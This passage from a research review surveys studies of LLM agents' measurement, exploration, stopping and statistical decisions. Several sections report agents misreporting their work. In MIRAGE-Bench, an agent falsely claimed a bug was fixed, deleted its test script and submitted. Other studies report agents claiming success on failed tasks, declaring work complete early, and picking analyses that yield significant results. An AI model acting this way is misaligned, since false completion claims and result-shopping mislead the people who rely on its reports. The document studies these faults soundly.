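An agent may also take too few readings because measuring is only part of its job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each reading had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the models knew that readings were noisy and could be repeated. When their only task was to estimate one block's height, most models did reasonably well. When they needed the heights to build a tower, every model took fewer readings per block.

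With one reading per block, a 9 cm block measures larger than a 10 cm one about 23% of the time. With five readings of each, this falls to about 5%. In one log, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

To separate this from a lack of ability, the researchers used each model's errors on the height-only task to simulate the towers it would have built with that accuracy. They scored the real towers on a scale where 0 means no better than random choice and 1 means as good as the model's abilities allowed. Most models fell short of 1 when they had to measure the blocks first. The length of the text they had to process didn't explain the drop, and telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap. So a good result on a measuring test may overstate how carefully the same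 model will measure during a longer job.

Everitt and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents design experiments to work out the laws of simulated worlds. When the researchers added noise, the model's logs showed that it recognised the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect, but scores in a world with only two particles still collapsed once the noise exceeded 20%.

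### Choosing between uncertain options

Researchers often study this kind of choice with bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees its payoff, without knowing in advance what each option pays on average. When the agent picks the option that looks best so far, it gets another reading of that option but learns nothing about the others.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran three models through 100 choices between two options, 200 times per condition. When both options gave a reward 25% of the time, the models settled on one of them. At the least random setting, they chose the same option at least 80 times in 90% to 97% of runs. This didn't reduce their expected reward, since the options were equally good. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%,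 the models chose the better one at least 95% of the time at that setting and rarely re-checked the other. But they almost always began with the first option listed, which was also the better one, so the test didn't show what they would do after starting with the worse one.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to choose which of two other agents to delegate work to. They typically committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a search for the highest point on a curve. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often settled on a local peak early and used most of its remaining budget nearby.

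The names of the options can also affect an agent's choices. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, scored runs from 0, for always choosing the best of three options, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16, almost the same as a standard bandit algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's score rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, although these payoffs had no noise and trying each option once would have shown which was best. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite resisted most, but not all, of the misleading names. In the build example, calling the two versions "baseline" and "optimised" might therefore affect which one an agent re-tests, and neutral names would be a simple precaution.

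### Agents with statistical tools

Recent models can usually do the arithmetic. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) gave models a raw list of payoffs from five options and asked which had the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the lists grew longer and the averages got closer together. This fits the small effect of the running summary in Wellocate, since a model that can already work out the averages gains little from a summary.

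GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better on harder numerical puzzles, where the best option depended on changing conditions, when they could write and run code. But when the conditions were described in words and the payoffs were less regular, GPT-4o with code did worst of all the set-ups tested. A simple linear regression, which was right about 70% of the time, beat all of them.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven chemistry and biology datasets, with and without a tool that predicts the value of each untested candidate and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Each experiment looked up a stored result, so the study tested whether agents try unfamiliar candidates, not whether they re-test the same ones. Without the tool, the models stayed close to candidates they had already tested, though they wrote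 about exploring in 92% of their reasoning records. They also changed their beliefs too much in response to new results. The tool moved their choices about halfway towards those of statistical methods that seek out uncertain candidates, but didn't reliably improve their results.

Removing the list of past results from the prompt had a larger effect on exploration. The agents could still use the data through the tool, and their choices became about as exploratory as those of a standard statistical method. With only seven datasets, Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether this improved the final results. The list's influence may help explain why the running summary made so little difference in Wellocate, since the summary also kept showing the model the measured candidates.

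Agents with full access to tools still mistake noise for progress in research tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' conclusions about their own experiments with the logged results. In a contest to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the experiments that agents judged to be improvements had beaten the best result so far in that run. Running the same configuration again changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real.

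## Experiments on when agents stop

In Wellocate, every campaign ended after 60 measurements, so the agents chose what to measure but not when to stop. In most procedures, the agent also decides when to stop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies faults in agents' records, treats stopping too early and continuing after the final answer as separate faults.

An agent can also stop too late if it keeps querying a source that no longer returns anything useful, such as a log search that keeps finding the wrong build. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a search tool fail, then recorded whether agents noticed and whether they stopped using it.

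### A search tool that fails on command

The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. At each step it could search, look up a keyword or submit an answer, and it had to answer by the eighth step. The basic prompt didn't mention this limit, and an agent that missed it got the question wrong.

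When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection, with no error message. Zhang and colleagues ran the questions under six schedules: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three bad results, or worked twice and then failed for good. An agent that quit at the first bad result would therefore miss the recoveries, and one that never quit would waste all its actions on a tool that never recovered.

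The researchers recorded what the agent judged separately from what it did. After a result, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. They discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence what the agent did next. For the unaided open models, they asked the question afterwards by replaying the recorded conversations.

### Accurate judgments, few stops

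The models recognised the failure, calling a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time wherever the researchers recorded judgments. Most models also called a paragraph with the needed facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first saw it, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called such paragraphs useful only 57% of the time.

After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point. The three smallest models would have succeeded 15–17% of the time if they had answered then, but what they actually did succeeded at most 7% of the time.

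The models might have kept searching because they expected it to improve their chance of success. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking other copies of the models to estimate that chance if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B was too optimistic about answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering.

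Agents may also have stayed with the source because leaving it meant giving up on the evidence, so the researchers added a slower backup search that always worked. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched at the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Its success rate was 5% when the main tool was failing and 50% when the main tool worked.

### Evidence or the clock

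An agent that stops and answers after five useless results may be responding to the results or just to the number of steps. If the source fails from the start, the number of useless results rises with the number of steps, so Zhang and colleagues compared histories of equal length. Suppose an agent sees five results in each of two runs. In one run, it judges all five useless. In the other, it judges the second useful and the last three useless. An agent that responds only to the number of steps is equally likely to stop and answer in both runs. One that responds to the number of useless results in a row is more likely to do so in the run with five.

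The researchers call the difference between these two probabilities the time-matched contrast. It is positive when an agent stops because of the evidence and zero when it stops at a fixed step or at the deadline. It was negative for all four unaided open models, at −2 to −11 percentage points. Reasonable behavior can also produce a negative value, because an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer. A separate analysis that accounted for this still found that each further useless result made the three smallest models no more likely to answer.

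### Telling the agent and enforcing the rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried five ways of making agents stop on the evidence:

- A stated budget: the prompt gives the limit of eight actions, shows how many remain and warns that a missing answer counts as wrong.
- A stated rule: the prompt tells the agent to answer from its own knowledge after five useless results in a row.
- A price: the prompt adds to the stated budget a charge of 0.05 points per search or lookup, against 1 point for a correct answer.
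- A running count: the agent sees how many results in a row it has judged useless, and has to weigh continuing against answering.
- An enforced rule: the harness keeps the count and, when it reaches five, removes every action except answering.

The budget, stated-rule and price prompts also allowed the agent to answer from memory. The table shows average success over the six schedules and the time-matched contrast in percentage points.

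| | Llama-3.1-8B: success | Llama-3.1-8B: contrast | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-8B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: success | Qwen3-32B: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 26.3% | −2 | 44.8% | −6 | 50.9% | −7 |
| Stated budget | 31.2% | −10 | 46.4% | −20 | 58.1% | 0 |
| Stated rule | 26.7% | +9 | 43.9% | −18 | 52.6% | +8 |
| Price per call | 31.7% | −17 | 45.8% | −19 | 57.5% | +9 |
| Running count | 26.6% | −14 | 42.6% | −15 | not run | not run |
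| Enforced rule | 32.8% | +37 | 47.4% | +33 | 57.2% | +33 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule when it was in the prompt, and Qwen3-8B didn't follow it. Giving the models a running count also failed, much as the running summary made little difference in Wellocate. The models could judge a result and see the total, but they didn't use the total to make a decision.

Like Wald's test, the enforced rule accumulates evidence and acts at a boundary. Its large contrast is expected, because the harness does the stopping. The rule also raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more informative. On fact-checking, where a guess is right half the time, the three smallest models gained 13 to 20 points.

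A short program that checked whether the result shared enough words with the question did about as well as asking the model for a judgment. Reading the judgment from the agent's own written reasoning also worked for three of the four open models, but Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote one down. A harness that depends on signals in the agent's output can end a run for the wrong reason. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), where agents had to attach a progress marker, a missing marker ended 22.7% of sessions and a premature claim of completion ended 1.6%.

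The threshold of five failures worked for sources that recovered after at most three. When the source recovered after five, the rule forced an answer just before the recovery, and Qwen3-8B's success rate was 19.7% with the rule, compared with 41.0% without it. Anyone using such a rule on a real instrument would need to know how long the instrument's faults usually last.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.8% with the stated budget, 23.7% with the enforced rule, and 37.5% with both. It mainly failed by answering too early, which a rule that only forces it to stop can't prevent.

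### Equal success, different stopping

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B succeeded nearly equally often with the stated budget and with the enforced rule, and the small differences could be chance. But the agents stopped for different reasons in the two conditions. With the budget stated, the three smallest models gave 51–79% of their answers to a failing source on the last permitted action.

The researchers then doubled the limit to 16 actions. With the budget stated, these models' median answer came at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. Llama-3.1-8B's searches and lookups on a failing source rose from 7.0 to 14.4 per question, and its success rate there went from 5.7% to 5.0%. Under the enforced rule, its median answer still came at the sixth action, and its searches and lookups went from 5.1 to 5.2 per question.

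Measuring only success would have missed this difference because extra searches carried no penalty. If each search had been a benchmark run taking several minutes, the stated budget would have doubled the time spent on a dead source for no benefit. An evaluator can detect deadline-driven stopping by changing the deadline and checking whether the agent's stopping point changes too.

With the budget stated, Qwen3-32B answered around the sixth action, well before the limit. Its time-matched contrast was zero, so the early stop may not have been a response to evidence. With twice the budget, it answered one step later and made 46% more calls for no clear gain.

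### The partial exception of Claude Sonnet 5

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared a source that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had failed from the start (95% interval 5 to 18). It answered 69 of 100 questions when the source failed throughout.

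Even so, the unaided Sonnet 5 had used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. The rule raised Sonnet 5's success on a failing source from 40% to 51%. The average gain over the six schedules was only 2.2 points, which could be chance with 100 questions. The comparison behind the exception was also exploratory, so it suggests a difference between models but doesn't establish one.

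Stopping based on evidence isn't always the most successful approach. When each call had a price, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question and averaged 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions, even though its decisions to stop hardly depended on the evidence. Part of the lead may come from formatting fixes that the researchers made only for the later runs, but a model that knows many of the answers can do well by searching less.

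### Submitting while tests still fail

The opposite error is to finish before the evidence supports it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in software repair in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They collected records in which GPT-4o submitted a repair even though its own check had shown signs that the bug remained. They cut each record just after the check, gave it to other models and asked for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, graded the replies, giving zero when the tested model treated the bug as fixed, submitted the repair or took no useful step.

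Among the eleven models with complete results, the share of zeros ranged from 18.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40.4% for GPT-4o-mini. In one of the original records, the bug produced rows of probabilities that were all zero. Some rows were still all zero after the attempted repair, but the agent wrote that every sample now had non-zero probabilities, deleted the test script and submitted. In another record, the agent noticed a crash that its own edit had caused but dismissed it as a separate bug.

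These percentages don't measure how often agents submit broken work in general, because the researchers chose moments when one agent had already gone wrong. The grader agreed with people on about 76% of a sample drawn from all parts of the benchmark. The models are also old now.

Plans can also end too soon. When Sun and colleagues asked models for a complete plan, 2.9% of GPT-5's plans and 47.9% of the weakest model's left out required parts of the task. When they supplied a partly finished record and asked only for the next one to three actions, models concluded prematurely much less often, at rates of 0.8–4.4%. As in the 50-step procedure above, even these low rates can add up over a long run.

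Studies from 2026 find the same error in finished tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims against the databases of simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signalled completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. This rate was higher on easier tasks, because agents claimed to be done after very little exploration. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SeekBench, in which 76.5% of runs by search agents trained with reinforcement learning ended in an answer before the agent had enough evidence.

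Newer models still falsely claim success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a robot and had to judge from images and sensor readings whether they had finished. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success on 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 on 34.2%.

### Long runs that end early

Early stops are easier to measure when a task has no natural end, because researchers can check whether more work would have helped. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs on two benchmarks that give agents hours to improve software or research code. On AutoLab, with limits of 2 to 12 hours, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of the allowed time. On FrontierSWE, with a limit of 20 hours, 77% of runs ended before the deadline.

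Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment, a design close to the time-matched contrast. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work for grading, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs. The current score didn't predict stopping. In 87% of AutoLab's voluntary stops, the agent claimed in its final message that the task was complete.

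Many of these runs had room to improve. For each run that stopped early, the researchers found other runs of the same model that had similar scores at that point and were still working. By the deadline, those runs had gained 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Runs that continue may differ from runs that stop, but when the researchers matched runs more closely on AutoLab, the gains were similar or larger.

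The latest models use more of the time they are given. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%. Inkling, the weakest model, used 8%. The agent ended the run itself in 91% of trials. All six models tested at several time limits scored higher with more time.

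An agent that uses most of its time may still have poor judgment about when to stop. When Cole and colleagues changed the time limit, the Claude models stopped after about the same share of it, so they worked longer when the limit was longer. This resembles what happened when the budget was doubled in the search experiment, except that here the extra time improved the results. The tasks had no pass mark, so an agent couldn't work until it met one.

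Two long research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) ended with less than half of the budget for model use spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, so ignorance of the budget doesn't explain why they stopped early. The paper also quotes a note on the public leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test of training language models. According to the note, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. Another session ended early in the trials on laboratory instruments described below.

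Telling an agent to continue doesn't always work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents writing fast code for graphics processors repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts and restarts. Each restarted agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, and mostly made the same decision again. Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate the effect of replacing an agent that quits with a fresh attempt. They found that using the leftover time this way and keeping the best result would add 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE.

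### Whether the two errors share a cause

Both errors could occur because the agent's decision to stop doesn't depend on the evidence. Such an agent would stop too soon when some other cue prompted it, and too late without one. The search experiment supports this explanation best, because some of its models made both errors. Unaided, Qwen2.5-7B answered about a third of the time after one or two failed results, but only 2% of the time after four or five. On questions with a failing source, Search-R1, a model trained to search, answered from memory after one or two searches 27% of the time and searched to the end of its budget 45% of the time.

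A change unrelated to the evidence could also turn one error, failing to stop, into the other, stopping too early. When the source failed throughout, Qwen3-32B answered 11% of questions with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on. But when the source recovered after two failures, turning reasoning on raised the share of questions it answered before seeing any real result from 2% to 47%. The long runs fit the same explanation, since agents there stopped after handing in work even when similar runs went on to improve.

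*MIRAGE-Bench* offers weaker support. It also tested whether models would repeat an action that had already failed several times. Across the eleven models with complete results, the rates of repeating a failed action and of finishing too soon correlated at about 0.6. Less capable models may do worse on both tests, so this doesn't establish a common cause.

In the search experiment, agents judged the evidence correctly but failed to act on it, whereas many other premature stops follow a wrong judgment. The agent that overlooked the rows of zeros, for example, acted consistently with its mistaken reading. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes an agent that had to remove layout warnings from a document using only approved synonyms. It stopped when the warning count reached zero, although it had used words that weren't on the list. The count was evidence about only part of the task. In OWE-Bench,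 agents overestimated their scores on hidden test cases by an average of 21 points, so stopping based on their own judgment would often have been premature.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested when agents stop in simulated physical environments. Some models tended not to notice that they had finished, while others tended to report success too soon, though their overall success rates were similar. This suggests that models differ in how readily they stop, which is a different fault from ignoring the evidence. When agents correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal. But 65–88% of the false reports came when the agent had made no progress.

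Agents may sometimes stop early for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after about 65 seconds without running an experiment. It seems to have treated one stage of an unattended task as its turn in a conversation. In the long runs, agents also couldn't see what other attempts would achieve, so they couldn't directly tell how much improvement was still possible.

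Unlike the search experiment, these studies of premature stopping did not record the agent's judgment and action separately at each step, so it is hard to tell whether an agent misread a failed test or read it correctly and submitted anyway. Forcing an answer after five useless results ends a hopeless search, and a fresh attempt uses time that an early stop would waste, but neither remedy corrects both searching too long and stopping too early.

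A separate judge might be better than the agent at deciding when to stop. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tested a model trained to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, which decided after each round whether an agent should keep searching. On three datasets, this worked better than using a fixed number of rounds, stopping at random or letting the agent decide.

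## Experiments on statistical decision rules

After measuring, an agent must decide whether its readings show an effect. Researchers can test this step with null samples, which are built to contain no real effect, so any effect the agent reports is a false positive. They also need samples with a real effect to measure the detection rate, the share of these samples in which the agent reports an effect.

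### Verdicts without a stated threshold

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) used both kinds of sample on a problem from finance. Each of four agents received 700 months of simulated returns on an asset and eight other series that might help to predict them. The agent could run code and try different forecasting models before submitting one. It then had to state whether that model would beat the historical average, a simple forecast that is hard to improve on. The instructions allowed it to conclude that no model would, and didn't specify how much evidence it needed.

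Of Liu's 350 samples, 110 were null. In another 80, one of the eight series explained 1% of the variation in the next month's return, and in the other 160 the signal was weaker. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on nine possible predictors (the eight series and the average return over the past year) and applied Holm's correction. Even a good test misses many signals this weak, because over 700 months a 1% signal lies about 2.7 standard errors from zero on average, and Holm's correction requires about 2.8 for the first of nine tests.

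| | False positives (null samples) | Detections (1% signal) | Detections compared with an equally lenient test, two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | −10 and +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 and −1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | −3 and +11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | −42 and −26 |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | |

All four agents reported effects in null samples more often than the test did. The agents had not been given a rule for when to report an effect, so these rates show how much evidence each one required by default. They did require some evidence, since they reported an effect in 16% to 42% of a set of 80 null samples, while the best of the eight series would have passed an uncorrected 5% test in 51% of them.

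Opus and Terra's apparently higher detection rates don't show that they outperform the test, because an agent that reported an effect every time would detect every real one. Liu therefore relaxed the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, and compared detection rates again. One estimate used fresh simulated samples, and the other used the agents' own samples, which happened to contain more misleading series than usual. For the three commercial agents, the uncertainty intervals for the difference in detection rate all included zero, so Liu found no clear advantage over the test. Qwen3-32B did worse than the test by both estimates.

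### Naming a 5% level

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to report a positive result only if it would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level, taking into account every model it had tried. The sentence didn't specify a test. Liu gave it to the three commercial agents, and also re-ran Sol and Terra without it in case OpenAI had changed those models since the earlier runs, so their baselines differ slightly from those above.

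| | False positives: no rule | False positives: 5% rule | Detections: no rule | Detections: 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

On the null samples, 100 verdicts changed from positive to negative and none changed the other way. The sentence was very effective at reducing false positives, and Sol did best, with none. But Sol also missed 94% of the real signals. False positives alone are not enough to judge the result, because an agent that never reported anything would also have had none.

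Suppose a researcher gives an agent 1,000 of these problems, and 100 of them contain a 1% signal. Without the rule, Opus would report about 74 real effects and 306 false ones, so about one finding in five would be real. With the rule, it would report about 45 real effects and 27 false ones. Sol would report 59 real effects and 180 false ones without the rule, and 6 real ones and few or no false ones with it. If findings are easy to check and missing a real one would be a serious problem, the researcher might prefer Sol without the rule.

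A stricter rule always detects fewer signals. With the rule, Opus detected 45% of the signals, compared with 39% for a conventional test with about the same false-positive rate, so Opus seems to have missed no more signals than the extra strictness required. Sol and Terra probably missed more than it required. The rule allowed about five false positives in 110 null samples, but Sol had none and Terra had one. A conventional test held to a false-positive rate of 1% would detect about 25% of the signals, compared with 6% for Sol and 15% for Terra. Liu does not establish whether the sentence keeps the false-positive rate to 5%, since the uncertainty interval for Opus extends to 8%.

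### What else moves the verdict

In a separate experiment, Liu gave the commercial agents the same 160 samples under three sets of instructions. One included a sentence stating that earlier research pointed to a real signal, one included a sentence stating that prediction was very unlikely to work, and one had neither. Opus reported a positive result in 32% of samples with the discouraging sentence, 46% with neither and 61% with the encouraging one. From the discouraging to the encouraging instructions, Sol's rate rose from 19% to 59% and Terra's from 34% to 87%.

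The sentence about earlier research was the same whether or not the sample contained a signal, so it carried no information about the sample. A forecaster may reasonably give weight to earlier research, but the encouraging version of the sentence also raised false positives. In the build example, a note that the developers expect B to be faster could have the same effect.

These samples were flawed because Liu had made them by reusing stretches of real financial data, and some of Terra's models used the repeats to forecast returns. When Liu counted every such run against the hypothesis that the sentence mattered, Terra's gap fell from 53 points to 42.

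When Liu repeated 40 of the original samples, two runs of the same commercial agent on the same data reached different verdicts 12% to 20% of the time. The agents were also overconfident. On average, after a positive verdict, Opus gave its model a 59% chance of beating the historical average over the next 360 months, but the model did so 41% of the time. For Terra, the figures were 66% and 35%. The stated probability added little to the verdict, because the agents reported a positive result exactly when they put the chance at 50% or more.

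### Choosing an analysis after seeing its result

Liu's agents chose both the models they tried and the standard of evidence. Fixing the threshold at 5% doesn't solve the problem if the agent can still choose which analysis to compare with it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, using experiments built from real databases, such as one of beer reviews. They randomly labelled users or products "treated" or "untreated" and changed nothing else, so the treatment had no effect.

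A language model then had ten rounds to find a good adjustment, a calculation that uses each unit's history to remove some of the noise. For example, someone who rated many beers last year will probably rate many this year, whatever the treatment. After each round, the model saw the estimated effect, its 95% confidence interval and its p-value. At the end, it chose which analysis to report. Eleven models each analysed 240 experiments. Each model reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, when 5% was expected.

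These rates are far below the 40% expected from ten independent tests, because all ten analyses used the same outcomes and the same random labels. Searching caused only part of the excess. The models' first analyses, chosen before they had seen any results, were significant 7.5% of the time, and searching raised this rate by about half, to 11.1%.

An agent can produce too many false positives even if it doesn't search for significant results. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example with two possible analyses. The agent reports the first with a probability of one minus its p-value, and otherwise reports the second. This is a mild preference, since the first analysis still has an even chance of being reported when its p-value is 0.5. But if there is no effect, 9.75% of the first analyses that the agent reports are significant at the 5% level.

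### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

Lock Before Reveal, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, uses software that divides the experiment into ten batches of up to 300 units. For each batch, the software locks the analysis before revealing the outcomes, then applies the locked analysis and adds the result permanently to the final estimate. The model may study the revealed outcomes freely, but can use what it learns only on later batches.

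With this rule, the same eleven models reported a significant effect in 6.8% of the experiments overall, with rates from 5.4% to 7.9%. When the researchers re-ran all the analyses that the models had proposed under the rule, using the complete data, and reported the most significant one, the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%. So the lower rate came from the timing, not from the models proposing safer analyses.

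The method works because treatment is assigned at random in the next batch, after the analysis is locked. Any error in the adjustment is equally likely to favour either group, so it cancels on average, however the model searched. A larger check used analyses that two of the models had proposed, with 2,000 new random assignments for each. The 95% intervals missed the true effect 5.0% to 5.1% of the time.

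In the build example, the agent would have to decide how to treat outlying runs before each new batch. But the rule doesn't cover when to stop. The interval is valid at a round fixed in advance, so an agent that watched the running total and stopped at the first significant result would bring back the problem of repeated looks.

The older remedy is to search on one part of the data and test on the rest, so neither step uses all of it. When He and colleagues used three batches for the search and seven for the estimate, the intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment. A fuller version of their agent used every batch for both purposes under the locking rule, and its intervals were 13% to 17% narrower. Liu also used separate data, testing the agents' submitted forecasts on the 360 months they hadn't seen. This kept false positives at or below 5%, but for the commercial agents it detected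 only 25% to 28% of the 1% signals.

Thomas and colleagues follow the same order of events, committing to a prompt before the next language model exists. They preregistered their experiment, then waited for the next eligible model. Six of the seven prompts and settings that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

If the agent has already seen all the data, locking comes too late. Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. They save the code of the reported analysis and run it on many random subsets of the data. They then divide the subsets into two groups: favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one, and the rest. Finally, they restart the agent from the original prompt on some subsets from each group and count how often it picks the same analysis.

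Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent picks the same analysis on 80% of favourable subsets and 40% of the others. If there is no effect, 3% of datasets are favourable by chance, so the agent picks this analysis 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 41.2%, of the time. It is therefore 0.8/0.412, or 1.94, times as likely to pick it when the data look favourable as it is overall. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 1.94, or about 0.058, which is no longer significant. If the agent picked the analysis equally often on both kinds of subset, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

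In simulations, this correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. It requires many extra runs of the agent, which are far slower than re-running its code. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, because the researchers use these descriptions to decide whether two runs chose the same analysis.

### Choosing the wrong test

An agent that tries only one analysis can still pick the wrong one. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, which has 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from medical statistics courses. Each task gives the agent a question, a dataset and a description of the data. The agent must choose a statistical test, run it, report the p-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The correct answers come from re-running the original experts' analysis.

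In one task, the agent has to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity, the share of the sample that consists of cancer cells. A few extreme points in the data make the two look strongly related. GPT-5.4 noticed these points but still ran an ordinary linear regression and reported a highly significant result. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, shows no significant link. The agents that kept querying a failed search tool also recognised a problem and didn't act on it.

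Miao and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. The first score requires only the right decision, and the second also requires a p-value close to the correct one. If the correct value is 0.03, for example, the agent must report a value between about 0.008 and 0.05. The hard tasks involve either more specialised methods or deliberate faults in the data, such as outliers.

| | Easy: right decision | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: right decision | Hard: p-value also close |
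|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Random guessing would get half of the decisions right, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is a poor result. Scores can fall below 50% because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's correct decisions on the hard tasks came with a p-value far from the correct one, which suggests that some were right by luck. The stricter score may be too harsh in some cases, since the researchers accept that several tests can be defensible for one question. GPT-5.4 is also no longer a leading model.

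An agent that chooses the right test still has to interpret the p-value correctly. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, a study of earlier versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, found that their interpretations were sometimes wrong and highly erratic.

### What training changed

Fisher-R1 is a pair of small models that Miao and colleagues trained for this work, starting from the two Qwen models in the table. They generated 8,642 practice tasks from simulated data, so the correct answers were known. They first trained the models to imitate worked examples in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked at the data and checked the assumptions of the candidate test before running it. They then trained the models by trial and error, with a reward that depended 90% on the p-value and 10% on the decision.

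The smaller model did best on the easy tasks after both stages of training, imitation and practice. Before training, 36.3% of its p-values were close to the correct one. This share fell to 30.2% after imitation alone, but rose to 44.4% after practice alone and 65.7% after both.

The researchers compared one run of the smaller model on all 425 tasks before training with one run after it. The number of tasks with a correct decision and a close p-value rose from 124 to 212. The largest source of this gain was a drop in operational failures from 185 to 36. Cases where the agent chose the wrong method fell from 50 to 29. Training therefore improved the model's ability to finish an analysis more than its choice of test, though that choice improved a lot on some tasks. On tasks that called for a rank correlation, as in the tumour example, successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55.

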